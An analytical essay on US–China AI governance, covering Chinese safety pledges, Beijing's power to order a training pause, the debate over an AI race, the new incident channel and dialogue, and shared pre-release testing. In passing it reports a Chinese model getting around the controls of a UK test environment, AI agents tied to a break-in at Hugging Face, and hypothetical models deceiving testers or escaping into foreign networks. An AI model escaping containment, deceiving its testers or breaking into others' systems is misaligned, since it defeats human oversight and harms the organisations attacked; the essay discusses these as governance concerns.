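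Mint reports that in July, Z.AI co-founder Tang Jie told employees the company would spend two years working on AI that can improve itself. He also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance," including billions of dollars for research into how AI makes decisions. If Z.AI spends that money, it could become one of the largest funders of safety research in the world. So far this is only a promise to employees, and nobody outside the company can enforce it.

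Some engineers at leading Chinese laboratories told Mint that an existential threat seems distant. They trail the Americans by months or more, and they think the technology is still immature. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab adds that people at American laboratories may see more dangerous things because their models are more advanced. She also says Chinese researchers lack the same habit of studying AI's effects on society.

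Weaker models are usually less dangerous, so this view makes some sense, but a lag of several months only delays the danger by that long, and recent events suggest that the delay can be short. In August, about a month after the attack on Hugging Face, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the controls of a test environment at the UK AI Security Institute, researchers told Reuters. That month, Z.AI said it had matched the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, the system that had alarmed both governments. If that is true, Z.AI's engineers can no longer rely on a lag to make their models less dangerous.

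### One authority that can order a stop

The Chinese government can stop a company faster than any American agency can. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock market debut of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin. The party could also end the contest between Chinese AI companies by ordering them all to pause training at once. No filibuster or presidential veto could block the order, and the companies would not need an antitrust waiver.

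Chinese leaders also have a selfish reason to make that decision. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that AI threatens party rule as well as infrastructure, data and the military. The party tolerates no rival power, so it should be reluctant to let an AI system become one.

But leaders can order a stop only if someone tells them about the danger. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about a new illness that turned out to be COVID-19. An engineer who found that a prized model was deceiving its testers might expect similar treatment, especially if officials had promised their superiors a breakthrough. American companies missed warnings too, but Hugging Face could announce the attack, journalists could investigate it and California could sue. In China, the state can block such announcements, reporting and lawsuits.

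China also lacks an independent check on its leaders. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing some military uses, a judge blocked the punishment within a month. A Chinese developer that refused the army would have no comparable court to turn to. Nor has China proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, an idea Anthropic has put forward. Reuters reports that China relies on duties placed on developers, state-backed standards, security assessments and outside testing.

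The government's response to Mythos, an American model, suggests how it would currently use its power. Officials were alarmed by the model's hacking ability and pushed Chinese companies to match it. This was a reasonable way to prepare for attacks, but it led to a second dangerous model. Central control probably makes a pause easier to carry out once the leadership wants one. It also makes it less likely that anyone could force the leadership to want a pause, or correct the leadership if it waited too long.

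### Is there a race?

Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real* calls the idea of a race that must be won no matter what factually wrong and harmful. American politicians of both parties treat the race as a fact. The article quotes Vice President JD Vance warning that a pause could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.," and Democratic Senate leader Chuck Schumer saying that a country that falls behind on AI will fall behind everywhere.

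Plenty of evidence points to a race. Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and in September a senior official called it the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. The government is trying to build its own chip industry, and Z.AI and other companies openly aim for artificial general intelligence. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Chinese officials also reject calls for a slowdown. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman dismissed the September warnings as "fearmongering" and that a China Daily editorial called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance.

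Much of what China does seems inconsistent with a belief that finishing first in AI brings a lasting advantage. Its companies give away the weights of some of their best models. The State Council's 2025 "AI Plus" plan sets targets for how widely people and businesses should use AI, but no date for reaching superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under license. A government that expected the contest to end within a few years would presumably want every chip it could get.

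Each of these facts has another explanation. A company that is behind can publish its weights to win users, then stop once it leads. Bessent thinks China is ordering few chips because it wants to build its own, which is sensible for a country that fears the United States will cut off supplies. So the evidence doesn't rule out a Chinese sprint later. For now, it better fits a China determined not to fall behind in a long contest for economic and military strength than one racing toward a single decisive invention, and the belief that the winner takes everything is easier to find in Washington.

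Johnson's argument depends on China continuing at full speed while the United States slows down. Chinese officials have rejected a slowdown, but American executives proposed it, and Amodei combined it with tighter limits on China's access to chips. Rejecting a plan designed to keep China behind is weak evidence of how the government would respond to one that bound both countries equally.

### The incident channel and the dialogue

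The American and Chinese governments have been trying to talk about AI since Presidents Xi and Biden met in California in 2023. Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that at the first talks, in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials naturally see American proposals for limits as a trap. The two sides still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing the talks until Mythos appeared in 2026.

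Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng led a first round of new talks in September, alongside trade negotiations. Days later, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces their statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" and China wrote "AI."

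Progress since then has been modest. Before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. At the summit, Xi called for more coordination to keep AI under human control, and the Chinese account included a promise of greater cooperation. But the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

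Bessent described one agreement between Trump and Xi, on human involvement in military AI decisions. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first says that humans should take part in "any military decisions," then speaks only of major operations. This difference matters because most uses of AI in war are smaller than a major operation. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). United Daily News reported that the governments scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November.

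The channel is meant for cases when one country's AI system does damage in the other. If escaped American AI agents entered a Chinese power company's network, Chinese officials might think they were under attack. But as an investor points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, it was still unclear in mid-November what would count as an incident or who would answer the call.

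A hotline also depends on each government knowing what its own companies' systems are doing. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. OpenAI took about ten days to connect its agents to the July break-in at Hugging Face. If the victim had been Chinese and Beijing had called on the first day, American officials could truthfully have denied knowing about it, and Chinese officials would have had little reason to believe them. A federal reporting law like the FRONTIER Act would therefore make the hotline more useful, even though Congress would pass it for domestic reasons.

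### Making the rules visible

Chinese officials can read the safety frameworks that California makes companies publish, and American researchers can download Chinese models and test them. But neither side can see the models that the other country's developers have built but not released, or check whether those developers follow their rules when no one is monitoring them.

*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that China and the United States start by agreeing on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They would then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a side that fails to report them. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told the account that his state could move first while the federal government is slow. In the Chinese business publication Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that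 the next subject should be what developers must do before they release a system.

Testing, Abiri's subject, may be the easiest place to begin, because both countries already do some form of it before release. They could compare test methods and pass marks without handing over models or weights. Officials would have to keep some questions secret, but they could exchange the results of an agreed test, such as whether a model tries to leave its test environment. Each side would still have to trust the other's results, even though the Chinese government controls its press and courts and the American testing center has not been allowed to publish its assessments since June.
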